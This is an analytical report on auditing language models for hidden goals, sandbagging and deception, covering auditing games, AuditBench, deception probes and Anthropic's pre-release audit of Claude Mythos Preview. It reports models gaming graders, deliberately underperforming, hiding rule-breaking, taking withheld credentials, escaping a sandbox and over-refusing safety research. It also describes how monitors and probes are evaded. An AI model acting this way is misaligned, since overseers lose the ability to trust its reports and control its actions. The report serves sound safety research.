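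### Would the same audit work before a release?

The biggest obstacle is that the researchers had trained the model on documents that, in effect, contained the answer. In discussion of the work, one of them accepted that this had plausibly helped every technique they tried. When they gave the model an empty prompt, it produced information about the errors in 2.4% of samples. He expected that the rate would have been about zero if they had mixed the documents into the model's original training. *AuditBench* (2026), a later test over many models, found that models trained on such documents are easier to audit than models trained on examples of the behaviour.

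A misgeneralised goal normally comes without any such documents. If the warehouse firm searched all its training data, it would find only red boxes full of fragile parcels. Another reader made a similar point about language models, suggesting that much of the result might not hold if a model learned its goal from rewards, through reinforcement learning. Anthropic concedes that auditors cannot expect a small part of the data to explain fully what is wrong with a real model.

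Even without the documents, the goal would be artificial. In its work on auditing agents, Anthropic acknowledges that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models. In 2026, researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked AI agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Predicting the effect of a prompt is a different task from finding a hidden goal, but the result is a reason not to assume that success on planted goals will carry over to goals that nobody planted.

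The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model, and the organisers gave them an example. Before a release, nobody knows whether there is anything to find. The game also included no model without a problem, so it could not measure how often the teams would raise a false alarm.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) addressed part of this problem with an auditing game involving five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two left benign. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's checks for deception return nothing. Sam Bowman, who proposed the bumpers approach, acted as auditor. With about 2,100 transcripts from an automated behaviour tester, he correctly identified all five models within two hours.

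This is encouraging, but the saboteur models had not been trained to hide what they did. The automated tester's summary and scores pointed to only one of them, and Bowman caught the other two by reading the most suspicious transcripts himself. He also saw some warning signs in the benign models that he would have followed up in a real audit. Treutlein and colleagues say that models that conceal their aims or recognise tests could be harder to catch. With only two benign models, the game provides little evidence about the false alarm rate.

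The 2025 game had only one model, which is too few to estimate a detection rate across models. Even for that model, three successes by three teams with full access are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as about 30%.

Marks nevertheless told VentureBeat that researchers could probably catch a hidden goal in every case that occurred at the time, though perhaps not in future ones. The game's results do not justify that much confidence. In the same article, Hubinger, who also worked on the game, called finding hidden goals an open problem. Marks thought it "a little too early" to require such audits, but wanted the industry to seriously consider making them best practice within the year. He imagined developers giving a model to the people best at finding hidden goals and taking some assurance if they found none. The strength of that assurance would depend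 on how often those people find hidden goals in similar models that have them. Methods from the game have since informed Anthropic's audits of its own models, where nobody knows in advance whether there is a hidden goal to find.

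## AuditBench and the sandbagging game: detection rates over many models

Researchers need many models with known problems to estimate a detection rate, and models without any to estimate a false alarm rate. AuditBench, published in February 2026, provides 56 models with planted behaviours for estimating detection rates. An AI agent that could only chat with these models identified the planted behaviour about a third of the time. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58%. A December 2025 game about sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests) also included honest models. Its human auditors at first missed one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three honest models. Both results come from artificial models, which may be easier or harder to audit than a model whose goal went wrong in ordinary training.

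### Fifty-six models and one automated auditor

*AuditBench* trained Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering users or encouraging them to become emotionally attached, appear in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One assistant subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

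The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that displayed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the assistant as having the behaviour, much like the documents about reward models in the 2025 game. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. They trained half of the models only to imitate answers that gave nothing away. They trained the other half on examples of confessions to avoid as well, and this half confessed less often. With fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them, there were 56 models in total.

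The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers told it that each model it audited had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, it had to make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

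With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box tools let it write the start of the model's answer, have the model write the user's next message, or have the model continue a plain text. None of them helped when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When a second AI model generated many varied inputs and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% with plain texts, 53.2% with user messages and 51.6% with prewritten openings. No white-box tool did as well. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those instead.

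These figures are close to detection rates, but a regulator could not use them as they are. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. An agent that must always make ten guesses would report ten problems even in a sound model. The 56 models also share 14 behaviours, so they provide less evidence about detecting an unfamiliar problem than 56 different behaviours would. In one respect the test is stricter than a regulator might need, since the agent had to identify what was wrong, not just detect a problem.

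### Where white-box tools helped, and where they got in the way

On average, white-box tools clearly helped with only one of the four groups of models:

| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they trained the model to hide it | Average effect of adding a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Documents | Imitation, plus confessions to avoid | Success fell by 3.5 percentage points |
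| Conversations | Imitation only | Success changed by less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Imitation, plus confessions to avoid | Success fell by 3.8 points |

The success of the black-box tools also depended heavily on how the models had been trained. Having the model continue plain texts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the first group in the table. On the last group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. The same audit could therefore meet a minimum detection rate or fall short of it, depending on which models the regulator tested it on. The researchers say that nobody knows which group best resembles future frontier models.

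White-box tools did find some things that chat missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. With an activation oracle, a verbaliser trained on known answers, it succeeded in 14. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, and this model was one of 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools. No white-box tool helped with the assistant that praised Anthropic's researchers. Asking that assistant to write the user's messages exposed it, because the users it invented kept claiming to work at Anthropic. The tools did not include natural language autoencoders.

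Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent ignored the tool. In two-thirds of the runs with a tool for making the model continue a plain text, the agent never used it. Other tools distracted it. When it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated behaviour tester, it asked the model far fewer questions of its own and often pursued Petri's themes, such as self-preservation. The summaries helped it find some behaviours that take several turns to appear, but its overall success rate fell to 30.9%.

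The agent also struggled to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A developer that shows its tools can detect signs of a bad goal would therefore still have to show that its auditors would interpret those signs correctly. A person, or a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5, might do better.

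The researchers also found a behaviour they had not planted, in which some models continued past the end of their answer and wrote the user's next message. Another AI model flagged this while reading the agent's transcripts, and a closer check found it in about 20% of the transcripts. The cause was an error in the training data, so the researchers retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. The figures above come from the repeated experiments. In this small example, an audit caught a real accident using only transcripts.

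### A game that included honest models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK's AI Security Institute ran with Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. The game concerned hidden abilities, not hidden goals, but the auditors faced a similar difficulty, because a model that hides an ability can look just like one that lacks it.

A red team prepared five models and chose the tests. It had trained two of the models to underperform unless the input contained a cue known only to the red team. One underperformed on most of the tests, and the other only on a set of hacking challenges. Both had learned to make the kinds of mistakes that a weaker model makes. The other three models did not sandbag. The red team had given two of them odd but harmless habits, and had padded the third, a small model, with layers that did nothing, so that it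 looked like a larger model doing badly.

A blue team then had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It had the models' weights but could not train the models. To win, it had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and at most 50% confident that each honest model was. It got one of the five models right. It was more than 90% confident that each honest model was sandbagging, and it named one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the rules, but its ranking of the models was still poor.

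The team relied mainly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts. Reading transcripts did not work because the best sandbagger's mistakes looked genuine, while the honest models kept doing things that seemed suspicious. An AI tool used for the reading flagged one honest model's accuracy of 49.9% as possibly deliberate because it was so close to half. The team tried prompts that might unlock hidden ability, including some that should have made no difference, such as Bible verses. Some honest models improved more than the sandbagger did, so improvement was weak evidence of sandbagging.

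Linear probes did better. The team fitted them on activations recorded while a model played an honest or a dishonest character, then applied them to the tests. They gave high readings on many tests for the sandbagger that the team cleared. However, they also responded to the harmless habits, and the team did not trust them enough to base its verdict on them. This caution was partly justified, because on the other sandbagger the probes gave no higher readings when it was underperforming than when the cue had unlocked its full ability. The team made little use of its best evidence because nobody knew how often it was right, and a measured false alarm rate would have helped them judge that.

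The probes also had an advantage they might not have in practice, because the rules barred the red team from training its models against white-box tools. The red team could only add behaviours that it expected to confuse those tools.

The blue team had done much better in an earlier trial game, which had simpler sandbaggers and honest models without distracting habits. It caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused none of the honest models. An audit's false alarm rate therefore depends on which sound models it is tested on, just as its detection rate depends on which bad ones. Real models have plenty of oddities, so a developer could make its audit look more precise than it would be in practice by testing it on sound models that have none.

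### Removing a hidden weakness without detecting it

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question and measured how much the model's score on the whole test rose. The sandbagger that it had cleared improved so much that the team changed its mind. The team also cleared one of the honest models but became less sure about the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. It ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges. When the researchers tried it later, that sandbagger's score rose by about 35 points.

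The method's weakness is that honest models can improve too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions after training on a single example, so the team kept accusing it of sandbagging. On tic-tac-toe, most models' results went from varied to nearly perfect because their opponent always played the same moves, so they could copy one winning game. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing sandbagging before a test of ability, but it is less reliable for detecting it.

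Developers cannot deal with a hidden goal in the same way because, as Hubinger argued, a model that hides its goal already gives the right answers. A developer therefore needs to know whether a model is hiding a goal, even though it may not need to know whether the model was hiding an ability.

### Why planted behaviours may be too easy to find

When researchers train a model on one narrow subject, that training may leave marks that ordinary training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested this by comparing models before and after such training. They gave both versions the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the subject. At each of the first five positions *j* in a text, they recorded the activations **h** in the middle layer and averaged the difference:

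**δ**ⱼ = average of (**h**ⱼ after training − **h**ⱼ before training)

The researchers could often identify the subject of the training from this difference, which should have carried little information about that subject if the training had affected nothing else. They translated the difference into the words it most resembled, and they added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For one model, which had acquired a strong preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, the difference translated into words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

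They then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5, which had to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. When it could ask the models five questions, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of them. It reached 82% with no questions, but only 39% without the activation differences, even with 50 questions. But Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, the kind that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

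They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can improve slightly by making baking-related words more likely in every context. When they removed the difference from the activations of three models, all three did worse on their training documents, and two did better on ordinary text. Mixing unrelated text into the training data made the traces much weaker. When half the text was unrelated, no agent's average score was higher than the score for merely identifying the subject. The mixing also weakened the planted beliefs in some models.

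Some AuditBench models were trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary chat, and these models were harder to audit than those trained on documents. That fits this explanation, although the documents also stated the behaviour outright, which would have made those models easier to audit. AuditBench's agent did not compare models before and after training, so it could not use this particular shortcut. A developer auditing its own model could make the comparison, but it might learn little, because a misgeneralised goal comes from the same broad training as the model's useful skills. If the warehouse firm compared its robot with an untrained one, the difference would include everything the robot had learned about driving, lifting and red boxes.

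Planted behaviours may also be harder to find in some respects. Taylor and colleagues point out that their sandbaggers were trained directly to underperform, so their written reasoning contained no plan for an auditor to find. If a model came to underperform through its own reasoning, the plan might appear in what it wrote.

How much a model says about its planted behaviour also affects the comparison between tools. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their planted bias more often, with a rank correlation of 0.79. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark, controls for this by including models that explain their decisions truthfully, models that give no explanation and models that give misleading ones. With truthful models, black-box questioning did at least as well as every white-box method. Access to the internals helped only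 when the tool picked out the features the decision depended on. The lead of black-box tools on AuditBench may therefore partly reflect how much its models reveal. That lead shrank on the models that were best at hiding their behaviour, but the white-box tools did not overtake the black-box tools there.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

The most direct answer to doubts about planted behaviours is to look for behaviours that arose by accident. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that has found some. The auditor guesses a behaviour, writes blatant examples of it, and trains the model on them while adjusting only a small random share of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour, even if hidden, should learn it faster than one that does not. If the auditor adjusts too few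 weights, no model learns anything. Adjusting all of them removes the difference, because every model then learns the behaviour.

The researchers first built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review its answers, and the other never misbehaved. Ten kinds of prompting attack failed to distinguish the models in a pair, but limited training distinguished them in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from a model without the planted behaviour, although the researchers had selected these seven because they showed their behaviours clearly.

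Kane and colleagues then turned to ordinary models. In a large automated search, other researchers had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it never ran, but had found no prompts that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane's team trained the model on examples of each behaviour, adjusting 5% of the available weights, and compared the result with adjusting all of them. The limited training achieved 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and none of it for the other two behaviours.

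This is rare evidence that a method works on a problem that came from ordinary training. But a false claim about code does not necessarily indicate a goal, and the auditor has to think of a behaviour before testing for it. The warehouse firm could briefly train its robot to carry nails in red boxes and see whether it learned unusually fast, but it would think to do this only if it already suspected that colour mattered. Kane and colleagues have also not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

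### Probes for deception

Linear probes need the least compute of the white-box tools for finding deceptive models. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier probes with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. But AUROC averages over every possible threshold for raising an alarm, so a high score doesn't show how well a probe works at the single threshold a developer has to pick.

*AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for its falsification probe. The probe caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that wrongly flagged 2% of the neutral steps in an agent's work, but only 18.9% at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1%. If the errors are independent, an honest agent that takes 50 steps has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 2% threshold (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). People could use such a probe to choose which transcripts to read, but not to decide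 whether to release a model.

These figures also call for caution because the agents were Gemini models, while the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed transcripts of the agents' actions. The probe therefore detected signs of falsification in the transcripts, not in Gemini's internal state. This is useful, but a good reader might find the same signs, so the probe does not provide the independent evidence that an auditor hopes to get from a model's internals.

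Probes can also learn the wrong thing, for much the same reason as models. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a model knows a secret and has to tell allies the truth about it and rivals the opposite. In conversations with allies, the model's answer always matches the truth, so a probe fitted only on those conversations may learn to detect the answer instead of the truth. When the researchers tested such probes on conversations with rivals, the AUROC fell close to zero, meaning the probes classified lies as truths almost every time. Probes fitted on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. The truth was therefore readable from the activations, but the researchers needed examples of the model deceiving someone to fit a probe that could read it.

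### When is a model really deceiving?

Such examples are hard to label with confidence. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), who all work at Google DeepMind, argue that the field lacks clear cases of the kind of deception that matters most, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal.

They compare simpler kinds of deception to animal behaviour. An opossum misleads predators by playing dead, but it does so by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be doing something similar, without representing what Alice will believe. A probe that detects this kind of reflex might miss planned deception, and vice versa. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model adapts to what its audience believes.

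Role-play causes a different problem. In one test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a secure site and knows of an incident there, and the president asks whether everything is safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes, but it also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, so it may have been writing fiction for a user who wanted fiction. When the researchers asked it who would write prompts like these, it often suggested an AI safety researcher.

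A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it held to this claim so firmly that they thought the claim might no longer count as a lie. If so, a test that labelled Gemini's answers as deceptive would mark a probe wrong for correctly classifying them as honest.

One way to avoid these questions is to define deception by its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) counts a signal as deceptive if it gives someone a false belief and leads them to act to the system's benefit, whatever the system intended. This definition makes cases easier to label and may be enough for a regulator who cares about harm to users. It is less useful for predicting what a model will do in a new situation, since a reflex and a plan could have the same effect in a test but lead to different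 behaviour outside it.

Planted behaviours do not solve the problem either, because researchers know what they trained a model to say but not whether it believes what it says. The clearest labels come from models that state in their written reasoning that they intend to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept these labels for current models but warn that a detector tested only on them may have learned to recognise deception that a model has put into words. An auditor can already find that by reading the reasoning. The case for white-box tools rests on models that keep such plans out of their written reasoning, and nobody yet has a reliable set of labelled examples for those models.

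## Claude Mythos Preview: a look inside a frontier model before release

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to defend software against hackers. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains why the company judged the risk from the model's own misbehaviour to be very low, though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document about the model's abilities and safety, describes the tests behind this judgement. Nobody had planted a goal in Mythos Preview, so the audit shows how a developer uses interpretability when it doesn't know what there is to find. The white-box tools mostly helped Anthropic explain bad behaviour it had already noticed. Anthropic's check before internal use missed the worst of this behaviour, which the company attributes mainly to accidental misgeneralisation.

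### Five ways training could go wrong

Anthropic lists five sources of misalignment. It sorts them by whether a developer could spot them in the data from post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Two should leave signs there:

- Direct misalignment. Training rewards the bad behaviour itself. A model that earns points for code that merely returns the expected test answers may then write such code for users.
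- Emergent misalignment. Training rewards one kind of bad behaviour, perhaps a mild kind, and the model starts to misbehave in other ways.

The other three may leave none:

- Pretraining misalignment. The model picks up a behaviour from the text it first learned from, and later training fails to suppress it. Anthropic thinks this is why Claude models have resorted to blackmail.
- Proxy misalignment. The model generalises wrongly from biased or unbalanced data, although each item may look harmless.
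- Deceptive alignment. The model hides its reasoning and deliberately behaves well in training.

Proxy misalignment is close to goal misgeneralisation, but it also covers habits that people wouldn't call goals. In the warehouse robot example, every delivery in the training data is correct, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would approve them all. The reviewer would have to look at the whole collection to see that all the fragile parcels were red.

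Anthropic has fixed one problem of this kind, in which Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Researchers traced the refusals to an imbalance between sets of training data on safe behaviour, which had made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features influenced the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training the model on safety research. It helped that users notice refusals straight away. Anthropic also gives a more worrying example, so far only theoretical, in which rewarding a model for long-term planning leads it to seek power, even though training rewarded only harmless results.

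### Why Anthropic expected misgeneralisation to be mild

Anthropic concedes that proxy misalignment is harder to detect during training, but expects it to be less severe. It sees no reason why such behaviour should be coherent, consistent across contexts, strategic or covert. Anthropic calls misalignment coherent if a single bad agent accounts for most of the model's behaviour, and context-dependent if only some situations trigger it. A coherently misaligned model could wait for the best opportunity to do harm, or take small steps in one conversation that further its goals in another. A model that misbehaves only on a few odd inputs would have to encounter one just when serious harm was possible, which Anthropic expects to be rare.

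But a goal that arises by accident need not be narrow. Anthropic suggests that, with perfect interpretability, researchers could measure the coherence of misalignment by the share of inputs that trigger misaligned computations. The warehouse robot follows redness on every delivery, so by this measure it is coherently misaligned. The maze agent also relied on its habit of going up and right throughout training. A proxy goal that earned reward throughout training is likely to be active on nearly all inputs, even if it does harm only where it departs from the intended goal.

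A model can also have a motive to hide things without being hostile. If its main goal is to finish tasks, and users reject work that breaks their rules, hiding a violation helps it reach that goal. Early versions of Mythos Preview tried to conceal some rule-breaking, in under 0.001% of interactions.

Anthropic's own diagnosis is the best evidence against its expectation. It considers the model's worst behaviour "primarily an example of accidental misgeneralization", of a kind it wouldn't expect to see directly in training. In Anthropic's defence, the model usually broke rules openly and to complete the user's task. The company also limits its claim to current capability levels. That limit matters because a habit of pushing past obstacles does more damage in a model that can find security holes in major operating systems.

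Anthropic adds that its audit provides less evidence about narrow, context-dependent misalignment than about coherent misalignment. Neither the training data nor the audit therefore offers much protection against the kind of misgeneralisation the company has in mind. It relies more on observing the model in use, starting with a pilot among its own staff.

### The 24-hour check and what it missed

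Anthropic let its staff start using earlier models as soon as tests during training looked good enough. But Mythos Preview's abilities worried the company, so it kept the first usable version away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while specialists in alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen assessments. According to Anthropic, they ran an automated behavioural audit and repeated it while steering the model away from evaluation awareness. They also replayed a week of real coding requests and tested whether the model would steal its own weights.

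They found no coherent misaligned goals, and the model refused to help with the theft. However, they noticed that it sometimes claimed to have completed steps it had made up. Internal use began on 24 February.

A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all with early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation, it shut down all similar evaluations for every user, despite warnings to be careful. In several cases it read the memory of running programs to get credentials that staff had deliberately withheld. In one test, a simulated user told it to break out of an isolated computer (a sandbox) and message a researcher. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

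The 24-hour check caught none of the most concerning behaviours. Anthropic explains that its automated auditor is poor at simulating the very long sessions in which they occurred, and that testers need many transcripts to see rare behaviour. Only a small group could use the model during the check, which limited the variety of situations, and they concentrated on blatant failures because the deadline was short.

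Interpretability does not remove these limits, because its tools read the activations that a particular input produces. If nobody tests the situation that triggers the bad behaviour, the activations may show nothing unusual. The tools could do better with a proxy that is always active, such as redness in the robot example.

Related behaviour during training had also been a warning. In about 0.05% of episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it take a shortcut. Anthropic saw this but could not tell how it would carry over to real use. Hubinger had considered judging developers by how well they make this sort of prediction.

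### What the activations showed

Anthropic also searched the model's activations during training for signs of problems, which it had not done before on this scale. According to Anthropic, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and picked out features for a prepared list of concepts, such as deception and reward hacking. They regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. An AI system sorted the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

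In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files showing how its work would be scored. In another, the model needed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the tool for this, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, yet a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The researchers could not confirm much of what this label implies about the model's state.

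They also examined cover-ups that had been found in other ways. *Section 4b*, a summary of this part of the system card, describes a model that came across the exact answer to an estimation question in a database it was not supposed to use. The model submitted the leaked answer but widened its margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously good. Features labelled "avoiding suspicion" and "theft rationalization" were active. But the model had also written in its reasoning that the answer should not be too accurate, so a person reading the transcript could have caught the cover-up.

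Verbalisers added more in an episode where the model's written reasoning did not explain what it did. The model had to complete a task without using macros, which are stored sequences of commands. It used one anyway, and included a variable called "No_macro_used" that it set to true. A careful reader of the code would have seen that this claim was false, but the verbaliser also suggested a motive, describing the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work.

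In another case, the tools gave conflicting evidence about the model's motive. A safety filter stopped the model from writing a command that would switch off permission checks. The model accepted that the filter was right, then left a gap in its script where the user could add the command later. The autoencoder showed active features for evasion and secrecy, which suggested knowing deception, but the verbaliser's text described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features showed that the model represented getting around a check, but not that it represented this as wrong. An auditor using only the autoencoder might have reported that the model was knowingly deceptive.

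Steering experiments showed that a feature's label can be a misleading guide to its effects. Researchers cut off real transcripts just before a destructive action and let the model continue while they altered its activations. According to *Section 4b*, strongly increasing a feature for unsafe code made the model stop searching for credentials and refuse, apparently because the feature also represents the idea that such code is bad. Vectors for calm, positive emotions made destructive actions more likely, while those for frustration and paranoia made them less likely. A monitor for signs of hostility would have missed the emotions that made these actions more likely.

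These experiments give causal evidence about what makes the model act recklessly, but they don't identify a goal that explains this behaviour. Anthropic also ran them on early versions of the model, so the released version may differ.

### From activations to text and back

Anthropic's verbalisers for these models are the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. The verbaliser and its partner, the reconstructor R, both start as copies of the model under study, with R shortened to end at the layer that the activation **h** came from. If z is the verbaliser's description of **h**, training reduces the average squared error:

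L = average of ‖**h** − R(z)‖²

Untrained copies produce nonsense because neither has received an activation in place of a word before. The researchers therefore first train both on Claude's summaries of the text behind each activation. At this stage, the pair recovers 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations. The researchers then use reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions, with a penalty to keep the descriptions readable.

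The two models could in principle develop a private code, in which a description reads as ordinary English but carries information in some other way, such as the order of its points. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

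The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the verbaliser indicated that the model planned to end on "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

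### Their part in the Claude Opus 4.6 audit

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt written in English. The verbaliser's descriptions repeatedly referred to a user whose first language was Russian, well before the reply began and before any obvious clue in the prompt. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the prompt's mention of vodka, the one apparent clue, to champagne. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

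Here researchers used interpretability to trace a strange behaviour to its cause, which nobody had planted. The fault was visible in individual training examples, so it doesn't count as proxy misalignment. But the model had learned to guess a user's native language when it should have answered in the language of the prompt, and an audit for misgeneralisation has to find mistakes of this sort.

In another case, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. The verbaliser's output mentioned deception, but only when the model gave the answer, so the researchers did not think the model had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces how features influence an output, showed that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that more than on the tool's result.

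### Known errors and a test with a hidden goal

Further training does not make the verbaliser invent fewer details. Given a passage about Korean history, it may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed that claims about the general theme, and claims that recurred at several points in the text, were more likely to be true. But they could only check claims about the text, not claims about what the model was thinking. The verbaliser is also a language model, so it may infer things the activation does not contain.

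The method also produces about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) of description for each activation, which makes reading every activation impractical in transcripts of more than about 10,000 tokens. Mythos Preview's worst incidents happened in long sessions, so an auditor would have to know which parts to read.

For the test on the 2025 model with a hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their verbaliser on general text that did not include the planted documents. However, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, which had learned from those documents, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge. A developer could do the same with its own model, but an outside evaluator would need access to the weights.

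The results also depended heavily on which layer the verbalisers read. Those that read a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned errors in reward models, while those that read a layer two-thirds of the way through named individual habits but never their common cause. The researchers chose the earlier layer because previous work had found a relevant feature there. An auditor of a new model would not have that guidance, and Anthropic's autoencoder for Mythos Preview read a layer about two-thirds of the way through.

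### Explaining an episode and finding an unknown goal

When Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, the researchers had a strange transcript to explain. They knew roughly where to look and could test their explanation by changing the prompt or searching the training data. An auditor looking for an unknown goal before a release has to choose the inputs, the layer and often the concepts without knowing what is wrong.

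Anthropic's monitoring of training falls between these tasks. It went beyond explaining known incidents by finding transcripts that nobody had flagged, but only for concepts that the researchers already thought suspicious. A misgeneralised goal can depend on a concept that seems harmless. Nobody at the warehouse firm would list "red" as a warning sign, and the feature for it would not stand out in a comparison with ordinary deliveries.

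A verbaliser does not need a list, and its output might mention colour when the robot should be considering fragility. That makes it the more promising tool for this problem, but an auditor would still have to notice that colour was the wrong thing for the robot to consider.

### When the model recognises a test

In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit, Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. *Section 4b* gives figures for single turns. About 6.5% of turns contained signs of this awareness in the activations alone, while the model put it into words in only about 1%. A transcript contains many turns, so the share of transcripts with at least one sign is higher.

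Anthropic considers 29% low enough that the audit, together with its other evidence, gives a reasonably full picture of how the model behaves in extreme cases. But the average across the audit may be the wrong figure to use. If a model with a bad goal recognised only the tests most likely to expose it, the audit could fail despite a low average.

Such percentages also depend on how researchers count. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the activations at 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any point showed awareness of being tested. They found signs of awareness in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. But on a blackmail test, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 points mostly missed the relevant passage. The researchers advise using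 the figures to compare tests, not to measure how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

Anthropic also tested whether this awareness affected behaviour by suppressing the activations associated with it and repeating the audit. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Even with this steering, the model scored better overall than the two earlier Claude models did without it, according to *Section 4b*.

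This may be the audit's most useful white-box experiment for a release decision, because it addresses a specific way in which good test results could mislead. But Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that such steering would expose a misaligned model, and that it didn't use the steering in its most realistic tests, where the model worked with real tools and copies of internal code.

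### A misaligned model that the audit missed

Anthropic has tried its auditing process on deliberately misaligned models in four exercises. In the most recent one, the audit failed to detect a model that researchers had trained to put bugs and flaws into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. They had not trained the model to conceal this behaviour or avoid mentioning it.

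Anthropic says this fits its view that an audit can miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the tests. It also says that its staff did not use models in the way that would trigger the bugs, that its monitoring of models in use did catch the behaviour, and that its training monitors flagged the data behind it. The success of the training monitors gives little reassurance about proxy misalignment, where each item of data may look harmless. Staff can also start using a model differently whenever somebody introduces a new tool.

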